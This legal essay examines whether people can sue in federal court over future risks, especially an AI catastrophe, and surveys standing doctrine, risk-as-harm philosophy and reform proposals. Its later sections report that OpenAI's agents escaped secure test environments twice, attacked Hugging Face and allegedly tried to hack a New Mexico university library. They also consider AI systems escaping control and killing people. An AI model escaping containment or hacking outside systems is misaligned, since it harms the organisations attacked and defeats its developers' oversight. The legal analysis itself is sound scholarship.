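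The federal government can still help the companies in court. The Justice Department has joined a suit by xAI, Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026). The companies could also argue that one state may not regulate business nationwide. That argument is stronger against Florida than against California, where most of the defendants have their headquarters.

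Free speech is the other constitutional defence, and its strength depends on the order sought. Florida's request that ChatGPT stop using human-like language is the most vulnerable to this defence, because it would directly control what a chatbot writes. A ban on false safety claims is much less vulnerable, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Companies have also used the First Amendment against milder rules. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a challenge by the same Musk company, now called SpaceXAI, to a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data.

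An agent's break-in at another company is harder to see as speech, even though the agent works by producing text and code, because using words to commit a break-in doesn't make it speech. Training a model is somewhere in between, and the companies could argue that it creates something that speaks. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. If other judges take the same view, the companies will have more trouble using the First Amendment to defend the training that makes such output possible.

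## What the decisions assume about risk as an injury

The nonprofits in San Francisco can base standing on lost staff time. In federal court, people who have not yet lost anything must persuade a judge that the risk of future harm is itself enough for standing. The table compares twelve cases in which plaintiffs relied at least partly on such a risk.

| Case | Risk alleged | Probability | Severity | People exposed | Remedy sought | Standing? |
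|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lyons* (1983) | Another illegal chokehold | Not estimated | Injury or death | Anyone the Los Angeles police stop | Injunction | No |
| *Baur* (2003) | Brain disease from sick cattle | Not estimated | Death | People who eat beef | Ban on using the cattle | Yes |
| *NRDC* (2006, second ruling) | Non-fatal skin cancer | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000, lifetime | Serious but usually curable | The US population | Stricter rule | Yes |
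| *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) | Flooded coast | Already happening, future extent uncertain | Lost land | Nearly everyone, to some degree | New decision on regulation | Yes |
| *Public Citizen* (2007–08) | Car crashes | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000, lifetime (estimate rejected) | Death | All road users | Stricter rule | No |
| *Summers* (2009) | Logging where members hike | "Hardly a likelihood" for the hiker considered | Less enjoyment of a forest | Visitors to national forests | End to an exemption | No |
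| *Sancho* (2010) | Destruction of the Earth | Not estimated | Extinction | Everyone | Injunction | No |
| *Clapper* (2013) | Intercepted calls | Not estimated | Lost confidentiality | People with contacts abroad | End to the surveillance | No |
| *Remijas* (2015) | Card fraud | 2.6% already defrauded | Money and time | 350,000 | Damages | Yes |
| *Beck* (2017, laptop) | Identity theft | 33% (accepted for argument) | Money and time | 7,400 | Damages and injunction | No |
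| *TransUnion* (2021) | A business sees a terrorist alert | 23% in seven months | Damaged reputation | 8,185 | Damages | No, for the 6,332 whose alerts were unsent |
| *Hunt* (2025) | AI's effects on Hawaii | Not estimated | Mostly economic and social | Residents of Hawaii | Injunction | No |

Neither probability nor severity explains the outcomes in the last column. NRDC had standing based on a tiny chance of a curable cancer, while the veterans in *Beck* lacked it despite an alleged 33% chance of identity theft. Wagner feared the worst harm and lost. Some of the differences arose because different courts decided these cases at different stages.

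Bradley and Young (2024) explain another part of the pattern in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*. They think courts confuse whether the defendant's conduct will reach the plaintiff with whether it will harm a person it does reach. The plaintiffs in *Lyons*, *Summers* and *Clapper* all lost, and the doubt in those cases was whether the conduct would reach them. Results are mixed when the conduct plainly did reach the plaintiff, as with a gas that thins the ozone layer over everyone.

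The decisions also seem to rely on five assumptions, which judges have not always stated:

1. **A risk is a sign of later harm and not itself a loss.** Kavanaugh said this in *Public Citizen*, and again about damages in *TransUnion*.
2. **Probability decides, and severity hardly counts.** This is an inference from the wording of the tests and from *Beck*. Some judges have said the opposite.
3. **A court will be available once the harm occurs.** Judges often point to a later lawsuit, but that there will always be one is an inference.
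4. **A risk must single someone out.** Judges openly require a personal injury. Some also seem to require one that is worse than other people's.
5. **Judges can estimate probabilities before hearing the evidence.** This is an inference from the fact that they decide standing first.

### Is a risk itself a loss?

Leiter's *Substance or Illusion?* notes that judges struggle to decide whether a raised risk is the injury or only evidence that an injury may follow. The answer matters most for damages. Scheuerman (2013) describes Toyota owners who sued over a defect that could make a car accelerate by itself. Their own cars had never done so, and they did not claim to be frightened. Many courts rejected these suits, in line with Judge Frank Easterbrook's maxim "no injury, no tort". But if being at risk is a harm, anyone who owned a defective car had already been harmed.

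Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that imposing an unwanted risk on people harms them even if the risk never materializes, because they have a legitimate interest in avoiding it. She also argued that, other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and that frustrating this preference harms them.

Stephen Perry disagreed in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003). He thinks harm is damage to a core interest, such as life, health or freedom of movement. On his view, a person's interest in not facing a risk of injury derives from their interest in not being injured, so a risk that causes no injury, fright or indignity does not damage the core interest. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) reports his later objection that people can prefer almost anything, so on Finkelstein's view a risk would harm only those who happened to dislike it.

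Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, replies that Perry assumes his conclusion by setting aside cases in which a risk damages a core interest. She argues that someone who shoots at a sleeping man and misses has already harmed the man's dignity. This seems right about attempted murder, but the argument is less useful against a carmaker that never meant to hurt anyone. Placani leaves open which careless risks also offend dignity.

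Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, supports Perry with an example. Beth builds a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls, draws one, and shoots Adam if it is number 13. Adam knows nothing about it. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that 13 will not come up. Someone looking after Adam's interests who also knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does not harm Adam. Stefansson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that a purely objective risk can be a harm if one understands objective probability properly.

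Rowe's example is good support for denying damages after a danger has passed, because by then everyone has the predictor's information. It doesn't support refusing an injunction. Before the draw, a guardian with ordinary information would pay a great deal to have the machine switched off because of the harm the bullet could do. So even if Perry is right that risks are not harms, people at risk can still have an excellent reason to go to court.

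### How bad the harm would be

The Supreme Court words its tests for future harm, "certainly impending" and "substantial risk," in terms of how likely the harm is, without reference to how bad it would be.

Suppose one person has a 33% chance of losing $1,000 and another has a 1% chance of dying. One way to compare them is by expected loss. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected losses are

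0.33 × $1,000 = $330

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

The second is about 300 times the first. But a judge who required at least a 30% chance of harm would hear the claim of the person who might lose $1,000 and dismiss the claim of the person who might die.

If an expected loss of $330 were just enough for standing, so would be a chance of death of about 1 in 30,000. The risks that Public Citizen's statistician estimated are equivalent to expected losses of $120 to $830 per member. On an expected-loss test, the case would therefore have been close, and the outcome would have depended on whether his estimates were reliable.

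The contrast is even greater with small losses that are certain. Bradley and Young quote an appeals court that requires only an "identifiable trifle", so a person who is sure to lose a dollar can sue, while a person with a 1% chance of dying may not be able to.

Scalia wanted to avoid deciding cases in which nobody would ever be hurt. That is a reason to look only at probability, because a harm doesn't become more likely when it is more severe. If the risk of death is 1%, there is still a 99% chance that the plaintiff would have been fine. But a small risk of severe harm can matter even if the harm never happens, which is why a family whose house never burns down hasn't wasted its money on fire insurance. Straub took severity into account in *Baur*, and Stevens and Richardson later mentioned the idea, so lawyers can cite them when arguing that severity should count.

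### Whether anyone can sue later

Making people wait is fairer if they can recover their losses afterwards. Handfield and Pisciotta explain why in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, using the philosopher David McCarthy's ideas. Suppose a man exposes his neighbour to a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100. He could pay her the expected cost, $10, straight away, or guarantee to pay her the full $100 if she loses it. Either would offset her expected loss. Ordinary negligence law works like the guarantee, and so does Kavanaugh's answer to the woman ahead of the reckless driver.

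The guarantee is worth something only if the victim can collect. Handfield and Pisciotta imagine a company that carelessly exposes people to a chemical, raising their chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. The company will cause about a third of the cancers in the group. But each patient's cancer probably had another cause, so each patient may lose in court.

They also give the example of Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists there accidentally expose to radiation that gives her a small chance of an incurable cancer. No later payment could make up for an early death, but she might have accepted the small risk beforehand for a reasonable sum. They therefore think it may be better to pay her at once.

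Human extinction would make a later suit impossible, since there would be no plaintiffs, defendants or judges. Even a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the defendant. A company worth $500 billion that did $50 trillion of damage could pay for only 1% of it.

In theory, people could be paid in advance for bearing a risk. At $10 million per life, compensating eight billion people for a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cost $10 each, or $80 billion in total. But many people would refuse the $10, and Handfield and Pisciotta concede that the size of an imposed risk is often extremely hard to determine.

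An injunction makes more sense, and federal judges can issue one against a risk that is imminent and substantial. But if they require a high probability, convincing evidence may come too late for a court to prevent the disaster. Kavanaugh wrote in the mifepristone case that a plaintiff doesn't gain standing just because nobody else could sue. So although the federal rules seem fairer when someone can sue later, they apply even when nobody can.

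### Risks that single nobody out

Courts can reasonably require plaintiffs to be in danger themselves, but requiring them to be in *more* danger than everyone else is much less reasonable, and *Akins* seems to rule it out. Still, Kavanaugh complained in the tyre-pressure case that everyone bears risk equally, and Otake told Hunt that he had not shown how AI would affect him differently from other residents.

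Fan (2003), in a Yale Law Journal comment, traced the difficulty to an individualist model of rights, under which a person's right to sue comes from a loss. Fan thought this model left out probabilistic future injuries because they are not yet definite events. The future cancer patients in *NRDC*, whom nobody could name, are an example.

Some judges have accepted a prediction about a group as grounds for standing. Bradley and Young describe a 2008 appeals court decision that let the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, challenge a voter registration law. The law applied to about 200 of the branch's members and allegedly rejected 2% of minority applicants. At that rate, there was a 98% chance that it would reject at least one of them. A year later, Scalia rejected this kind of reasoning in *Summers*.

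The law professor Heather Elliott objects that if enough large groups joined together, they could challenge any failure to enforce the law. That would be a real change, but the objection applies more strongly to basing standing on the number of people at risk than to granting it to one person who faces a serious risk.

In *What is Standing Good For?* (2007), Eugene Kontorovich defends the restriction on economic grounds. He argues that barring suits over widely shared or undeveloped harms prevents inefficient results when many people hold the same right and would find it hard to bargain. Suppose a dam gives 10,000 people cheap electricity and a small risk of drowning. If any one of them can have it shut down, the resident most worried about the risk decides for everyone, and the others can't negotiate with every possible objector.

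This is a good reason to be careful about injunctions, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear anyone's case. A judge can hear the nervous resident's case and still refuse to close the dam, because the interests of the other 9,999 residents count when the judge chooses a remedy. If the dam is about to burst, all 10,000 have the same complaint, and it would be strange if that made it harder for any of them to sue.

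### Estimating the odds before the evidence

Judges usually consider standing before the parties have exchanged documents or questioned each other's experts. Bradley and Young write that judges and litigants struggle to assess probabilities, and that Article III doesn't specify how probable an injury must be. The judges in *NRDC* changed their estimate of the risk by a factor of about 20,000 within six months, even though the two sides' experts used the same model.

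Experts on a new technology may disagree far more than that. Suppose one puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and another, equally qualified, at 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ this widely, is about 0.3%. Standing law has no rule for which average a judge should use, or for whether to believe one expert and ignore the other.

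The probability of an injury also depends on how the plaintiff describes it. Bradley and Young give the example of a person whose private data a company has wrongly disclosed. The chance of a resulting fraud may be low, but if the wrongful exposure to risk counts as the harm, its probability is 100%, because it has already happened.

Judges often make predictions, such as whether an accused person is likely to flee before trial or whether a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction will probably win. But they normally hear evidence from both sides first. A plaintiff like McKay in *Clapper* may need the defendant's documents to show that a risk is substantial, and a dismissal for lack of standing ends the case before he can get them.

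### Hessick: any real risk is enough

The law professor Andrew Hessick would avoid most of these problems by removing the threshold. In "Probabilistic Standing" (2012), he argued that any real probability of harm should be enough for standing. A plaintiff would have to show that the defendant's conduct put them at some real risk, but the judge would not have to decide whether the risk was large enough.

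Hessick's argument fits the rule about trifles. If a certain loss of one dollar is an injury, it is hard to see why a 10% chance of losing $100,000 is not. He also thinks the present limits make standing unpredictable, and that judges can appear to follow personal biases rather than the size of the risk. The table gives some support to his claim that standing is unpredictable.

One objection to Hessick's test is that almost everything creates some risk. Every car on the road slightly endangers pedestrians, and even Judge Pooler's hypothetical meteorite suit against NASA would pass the test.

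But a pedestrian with standing to sue a careful driver would still lose at once, because the pedestrian has no legal claim. The objection is more serious for suits against federal agencies, because a general statute already lets people affected by an agency's decision challenge it. Under Hessick's test, almost anyone could challenge almost any safety rule, as Kavanaugh feared in *Public Citizen*, and agencies would spend much more time in court.

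### Nash: multiply the risk by the loss

Jonathan Nash, another law professor, proposed in *Standing's Expected Value* (2013) that judges use expected loss. On his view, anyone with a positive expected loss has suffered an injury in fact. He thinks the Constitution permits this, and that the only obstacle is the rule against generalized grievances, which he regarded as a limit that judges had imposed on themselves. (In 2014 the Supreme Court said that this rule comes from Article III, so the obstacle is now harder to remove.)

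Nash points out that courts accept uncertain harms in other kinds of cases. A person can ask for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' rights, before anyone has broken the law, on the assumption that the disputed conduct will probably happen. Speakers can challenge a law because it might frighten other people into silence. He suggests four reasons why judges have nevertheless neglected expected value, the first being simple confusion.

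Taken literally, Nash's test is almost the same as Hessick's. Any chance above zero of any loss above zero has a positive expected value, so severity makes no difference to who has standing. Severity would matter only if a judge set a minimum expected loss. *Standing Uncertainty*, a 2015 student note by Sand, points towards a more modest version that would keep *Clapper*'s "substantial risk" standard and use expected value to help decide which risks are substantial.

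Standing concerns the plaintiff's own injury, which weakens the objection that using expected value would admit every suit over a tiny probability of a vast harm. Critics reason that if extinction is an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it exceeds any minimum. But if a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction gives each plaintiff an expected loss of one cent. A judge who required an expected loss of at least $330 would dismiss that case, but would hear one in which the chance was 1 in 10,000, because the expected loss would be $1,000.

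The objection applies again if the judge adds up everyone's losses. An expected loss of one cent each for eight billion people totals $80 million. A judge who wanted to use expected value without granting standing to everyone who predicts a catastrophe should therefore count only the plaintiff's own loss when deciding standing, and consider the danger to everyone else when choosing a remedy.

Judges would still have to put a dollar value on the harm, but they and juries already do this when they award damages for injuries and deaths. Multiplying that value by a probability adds little work. It is harder to find a believable probability, which an expected-value calculation needs but does not provide.

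### Nash again: uncertain and irreversible harm

Nash addressed that problem earlier, in "Standing and the Precautionary Principle" (2008). Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* defines the principle, which comes from environmental policy, partly as restricting activities with uncertain but potentially serious consequences until the uncertainty is largely resolved. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in *Precautions & nature*, has a milder version, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

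Nash applied this idea to standing, arguing that when a harm would be irreversible and scientists can't say how likely it is, their uncertainty should not by itself keep the plaintiff out of court. Under his approach, a judge would ask whether the threatened damage could be undone, and would not require an estimate of its probability when nobody can give one.

The principle is easier to defend as a rule about standing than as a policy, because standing only gives the plaintiff a hearing, at which the defendant can raise the harm that delay would do. A policy based on the principle can stop useful work for years, and delaying a new medicine or energy source can also do irreversible harm.

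But a plaintiff can easily claim uncertainty. Wagner could have said that the collider's effects were uncertain and that losing the Earth would be irreversible. Nash's approach therefore needs some minimum evidence that the danger is real, as Johnson's test for the collider does, though judges could at least apply that requirement without choosing a number.

### Newsom: drop the injury test

Judge Kevin Newsom would go further than either professor and abandon the injury-in-fact requirement. He wrote separately in the Eleventh Circuit's *Mr. Eddie I. Sierra v. City of Hallandale Beach Florida* (2021), in which a deaf man sued a city for posting videos without captions. As Garmisa (2021) explains in *Reforms on Article III standing*, Newsom thinks a plaintiff who has a cause of action, meaning a legal right to bring that kind of claim, has standing without proving a separate injury.

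Under this approach, people at risk could sue if the law allows a suit before the harm happens, regardless of how likely the harm is. Negligence law normally doesn't allow this, but nuisance law sometimes does. Congress could also pass a statute that lets people sue over a specified danger, and judges could not reject their claims because the danger was too small. All 8,185 people in *TransUnion* would have had standing, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act gave each of them a claim.

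Nash's two proposals and Hessick's all face the objection that judges would displace legislatures by deciding how much risk society should accept. Newsom's is less vulnerable to this objection because legislators could decide which risks people may sue over, though judges would still have a lot of discretion under vague laws such as nuisance. The main worry about his approach is that Congress could let anyone sue to enforce any law. Newsom would use Article II, which gives executive power to the President, to stop Congress from handing the government's enforcement work to private people. Adler (2024) also favours such limits.

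Under that answer, it is still difficult to tell whether a right not to be endangered is a private right that belongs to each person or the public's interest in safety restated as an individual right. The law in Kavanaugh's example, which gives every American an individual right to clean air, would raise the same problem under Article II as under Article III.

The Supreme Court has shown no interest in the change. In *TransUnion*, decided seven weeks after Newsom wrote, it rejected the idea that a legal claim is enough for standing. Bradley and Young observe that in recent years every justice has accepted the injury requirement in at least one opinion.

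They therefore keep the requirement but would give standing a smaller role. Judges would ask *who* should decide whether a probability is high enough, and would usually look to the law the plaintiff is suing under to define the injury. Judges would also leave most timing questions to ripeness, a separate doctrine about whether a dispute is ready for a court.

This seems the most practical of the proposals, partly because judges applying the usual ripeness test consider how much hardship a delay would cause, which gives them an established way to consider whether a harm is irreversible. But Bradley and Young admit that largely abolishing the imminence requirement would contradict some of what the Supreme Court has said, and the Court has doubted whether ripeness and standing are really different. Judges could also end up estimating the same probabilities they now estimate for standing, to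 decide whether a dispute is too speculative to be ripe.

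## Who could sue in federal court before an AI catastrophe

None of these proposals is law, so anyone who wants a federal court to act before an AI catastrophe must still show injury, traceability and redressability. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (September 2026) doubted that people could. Whether a plaintiff can depends on who they are and what they ask for. The table assumes that each plaintiff wants an order that would make a catastrophe less likely, not just money.

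| Plaintiff | What they can already show | What probably fails | Is the evidence or the rule at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizen | They would be among the victims | Imminence, and redressability if they sue only one developer | Both |
| Organisation that an AI agent has hacked | A past injury with a known cause | Imminence, unless another attack on it is likely | Mostly the evidence |
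| Neighbour of a specific hazard | Nearness, and often noise or fumes | Redressability, unless the danger itself is local | Usually neither |
| Investor or customer | Lost money | Redressability, because the remedy follows the money | The rule, though a sensible one |
| State | Its own computers and property, and residents to protect | Imminence | Mostly the evidence |

### The citizen and the hacked company

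A nurse in Ohio who fears that an AI system will kill her along with everyone else is alleging a personal injury, and under *Akins* an injury can support standing even if many people share it. She would have trouble showing that the injury is imminent. If the best available evidence supported a 2% chance of her death within ten years, a court that ignored severity would find that chance too low, and more evidence would not help her. Nobody has evidence that good, so for now she would probably lose even if the court considered severity.

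Traceability depends on the kind of catastrophe. If an AI system escapes from its developer and kills people, the developer's own conduct is an obvious cause. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a virus, the terrorist's decision comes between the developer's conduct and the harm, and a judge following *Clapper* would be reluctant to predict that decision. A plaintiff would therefore have a better chance of showing traceability by suing over loss of control.

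Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, could seek damages for that past injury. To get an injunction, it would have to show under *Lyons* that OpenAI's agents are likely to attack it again. There is some evidence that the agents will escape again. In late September, OpenAI said they had again broken out of a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a headline carried alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

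An escape is not necessarily an attack on Hugging Face, though. Suppose the agents attack 20 organisations in the next year, picked at random from 50,000. Hugging Face's chance of being one of them is 0.04%. Now suppose instead that five of the attacks are aimed at AI platforms, because that is where the agents find useful models and data, and that each independently hits one of ten such platforms. Hugging Face's chance of at least one more attack is then

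1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The file-hosting company would need evidence of why the agents chose it, which OpenAI's logs might contain. It has one advantage over Lyons because it can't stay off the internet and still do business, whereas Justice White assumed that Lyons could avoid the police by obeying the law.

The date of the lawsuit could also matter. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court explained that the chance of a defendant resuming harmful conduct may be too speculative to give a plaintiff standing, yet serious enough to keep an existing case from being dismissed as moot. If Hugging Face had sued before OpenAI paused training, OpenAI would have had to show that the attacks would not resume, but if Hugging Face sues during a pause, it has to show that they will.

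Even if Hugging Face won completely, the remedy would be fairly narrow. A judge could order OpenAI to contain its agents better, which might also prevent some larger disasters. But Hugging Face's injury would not support an order against building superintelligence in a well-secured laboratory.

### Living next to the danger

People living near planned nuclear plants have won standing, indirectly, over a possible catastrophe. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), neighbours of two planned power stations in North and South Carolina challenged a federal law that capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. They argued that the cap was unconstitutional. The trial judge found that the company would probably not build the plants without it.

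The Supreme Court agreed that the neighbours had standing to challenge a law about nuclear disasters, because the plants would release small amounts of radiation and warm the lakes the neighbours used. It did not decide whether the chance of a nuclear accident was enough. The neighbours then lost on the merits.

Someone suing over the risk of an AI catastrophe could also try to rely on a smaller, more immediate harm. Suppose a family lives beside gas turbines that power a data centre where a company trains its newest model. The fumes are a concrete injury, and a judge could order the company to control them, but the company could then buy electricity elsewhere and train the same model. If the family instead won an order against the training, the company could keep the turbines running for other work. In *Duke Power*, the neighbours' lake would have stayed cool only if the plant was never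 built, so one order would have dealt with both the small harm and the large one. In the family's case, an order that dealt with one harm could leave the other in place, so it seems right that they can't use the fumes to sue over the risk of catastrophe.

A better candidate is someone who lives next to an automated laboratory where AI agents design and grow dangerous viruses. The danger is greatest nearby, the laboratory controls it, and an order to shut the laboratory down would remove it. An expert could start estimating the risk from records of accidents at ordinary laboratories. This plaintiff resembles the neighbour of the dam in Scalia's example and might well have standing. However, most of the danger that worries AI-safety researchers is not tied to a particular place.

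### Investors and customers

People who have lost money can easily meet the injury requirement. An investor whose shares in an AI company collapse after a cyberattack has a concrete loss, and can recover it if the company misled the market about its safety. But investors will find it hard to accuse a company of hiding the risk of a catastrophe if it has already warned them about it.

An investor who wants an AI company to slow down would normally have to sue on the company's behalf and show that its directors failed it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder in the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors for having no system to monitor food safety, after contaminated ice cream had killed three people. A similar suit against an AI company's board could follow an accident short of a catastrophe, but it would probably be in a Delaware court rather than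 a federal one, and directors can usually defend a risk they knowingly took.

Customers can sue over what they paid. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reported that a federal magistrate judge in California let customers continue with part of a suit claiming that Anthropic misled them about how much they could use its most expensive plans. Somebody who paid extra for a chatbot because its maker called it safe could plead the same kind of loss. They might also get an injunction. In *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), the Ninth Circuit let a woman who had bought wipes falsely labelled "flushable" seek an order against the label, because she could not otherwise trust it in future. But such an order would change only the advertising, so the company could comply by no longer calling its model safe and carry on building it.

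### The subscribers who sued over a slowdown

A lawsuit over a proposed AI slowdown shows most clearly how much an economic loss helps plaintiffs establish standing. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI business and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in San Francisco. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs hope to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

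The subscribers say the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition. They allege a public agreement to "pace the frontier", as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* put it. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The subscribers object to rivals agreeing to improve their products more slowly, but not to one company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

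The subscribers' injury is that a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly. If a $20 monthly subscription lost 5% of its value, the subscriber would lose $1 a month, which is clearly a concrete and personal injury. The companies' conduct would cause the loss, and an order against the agreement would probably reduce it. A rival company could not undermine that remedy, because the subscribers want to end the agreement itself.

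Congress has also helped them through the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law that lets a person seek an injunction against "threatened loss or damage" from an antitrust violation, and triple damages for a loss that has already happened. No federal statute gives the nurse in Ohio a similar right. So part of the difference between the two cases comes from the law each plaintiff can sue under, not from standing.

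For now, the subscribers are also predicting a loss, because a slowdown can hardly have affected their subscriptions six days after the essay. They would have to show that the four public statements amounted to an agreement, that the companies acted on it, and that the models would otherwise have improved faster. A judge might also think that a safer chatbot is worth more. But federal judges routinely decide questions like these about prices and products.

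A person can more easily sue in federal court over a slightly worse chatbot than over a chance of being killed by one. According to Huamani, the subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. That fear could not have given his clients standing, but their subscriptions probably can.

No court seems to have ruled on the suit yet. In a separate case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge threw out the antitrust claim, so paying for a product does not guarantee that a suit over it will succeed. An antitrust exemption from Congress could also end most of the subscribers' case. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow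 waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. The companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

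### A state

A state is probably the strongest plaintiff, even if courts stop giving states the "special solicitude" of *Massachusetts v. EPA*, because it can combine several of the injuries above. It owns computers that AI agents may attack. New Mexico, for example, could cite the alleged attempt to hack its public university's digital library as evidence of a threat to its other systems.

States can also sue to protect their residents. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue Virginia apple growers who had allegedly turned away Puerto Rican workers in favour of foreign ones. The Court held that a state has its own interest in the health and welfare of its people, as long as the harm affects enough of them. An AI catastrophe would clearly affect enough people, but the threat would still have to be real, so the state would have the same difficulty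 as the nurse in showing that the harm is likely enough.

In 1900 Chicago opened a canal that carried its sewage towards the Mississippi, from which St. Louis took its drinking water. Missouri sued, fearing typhoid, and in 1901 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. In 1906, after considering a great deal of evidence about bacteria, the Court ruled that Missouri had not proved the canal had caused its typhoid. The modern standing rules would also allow courts to examine the science before deciding such a case, if judges were willing to treat serious expert evidence of danger as enough for the case to begin.

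### What the companies' warnings prove

All of these plaintiffs would want to quote the developers. An AI company generally can't exclude its chief executive's estimate as hearsay, because the rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. But the estimate might not show a "substantial" risk. Even if a judge treated Amodei's 25% as the plaintiff's own chance of death, it would be below the 33% that Richardson thought *Beck* required.

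Incident reports are better evidence of whether a company's agents will escape again, because they describe escapes that have already happened. They are much weaker evidence of how bad the worst escape would be. Suppose a company reports 20 escapes, none of which killed anyone, and suppose each had the same independent chance of being deadly. At the 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with any chance from zero to about 14%. Even this range may be too narrow, because the next model may be more capable than the ones that escaped.

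A more useful document would estimate the chance that the company's own agents will kill people within a set period, such as three years, both with its present safeguards and with better ones. The first estimate would help show injury and traceability, and the difference between the two would help show redressability. Publishing both would be unusually candid, and the company's lawyers would probably advise strongly against it.

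### Suing every leading developer

A developer sued alone will argue that its rivals would carry on even if a court stopped it. Hunt could not just add the rivals after he lost, because the US District Court for the District of Hawaii told him to get permission before naming any new defendants. Suing all the leading developers from the start answers much of this objection. Suppose five defendants create 80% of the danger and other developers create the remaining 20%. If an order removed the defendants' share, the others would have to make their own systems five times as dangerous to restore the total. That could happen if a foreign developer took the lead, but a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that an order would remove all the danger.

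Adding defendants causes a new problem, however, because a plaintiff needs standing against each one. If each of the five companies creates a 1% chance of disaster, a judge who required 3% might accept the combined risk of nearly 5% but still dismiss every claim because each company's share is too small. It would be more sensible to consider the combined risk, at least when the defendants are doing the same thing for the same reasons. Otherwise, the same total risk could become too small to sue over just because it was divided among more companies.

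### Rights that Congress could create

Under *TransUnion*, Congress cannot turn a harmless violation into an injury, but it can still help people sue before a catastrophe, for example by giving them a procedural right. Suppose Congress required a federal agency to review every large training run for safety before it began, and let people sue if the agency skipped the review. As in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, "some possibility" that the review would change the agency's decision would be enough. This would also largely solve the problem with rivals if the review applied to all of them.

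The plaintiff would still need a concrete interest that the training threatened. Wagner had a procedural right of this kind in the collider case, and he lost because he had shown no credible threat. The right would therefore not help someone without credible evidence of danger. It would help the laboratory's neighbour and a state with vulnerable computers, and it might help the nurse if she had such evidence but could not say when the disaster would come.

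Congress could also give people a right to information, such as each developer's estimates of catastrophic risk. The voters in *Akins* had standing because a statute entitled them to a list of donors. A resident who wanted the estimates to decide how to vote, or whether to live near a laboratory, would have a similar argument. Since *TransUnion*, she would probably also have to show that not having the estimates had harmed her. If she won, she would receive the estimates, which might be the evidence she needed for a second lawsuit.

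### Suing for a share of the penalty

A third way to sue does not require the plaintiff to have been injured. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf against someone who has defrauded it and keep part of what the court awards, usually between 25% and 30% if the government does not take over the case. Jonathan Stevens used this law to accuse his former employer, a Vermont environmental agency, of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects.

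Stevens had lost nothing himself. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), Scalia wrote that his hope of a reward did not count as an injury, any more than a bet on the result would. But the United States had an injury, and Congress had in effect assigned Stevens part of its claim. A person who receives a claim in this way can rely on the original owner's injury. Scalia also pointed to a long history of such suits in England and early America. (Stevens lost anyway, because the Act did not let private people sue a state.)

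An AI law could work the same way. Congress might forbid developers to train certain models without adequate containment, set a penalty of $10 million, and let whoever proved a violation keep 25%. An engineer who knew the containment was inadequate could sue before anyone was hurt and keep $2.5 million if she won. She would have to prove the violation, but she would not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

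The government's injury is harder to identify here, because poor containment costs the Treasury nothing, whereas Vermont had allegedly taken federal money. But Scalia also mentioned that a violation of its laws injures the United States as a sovereign. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a federal appeals court held that this kind of injury was enough for standing, even though the violation had cost the government nothing. A statute let anyone sue over false patent markings and keep half the penalty, and Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, had sued the company for selling bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s.

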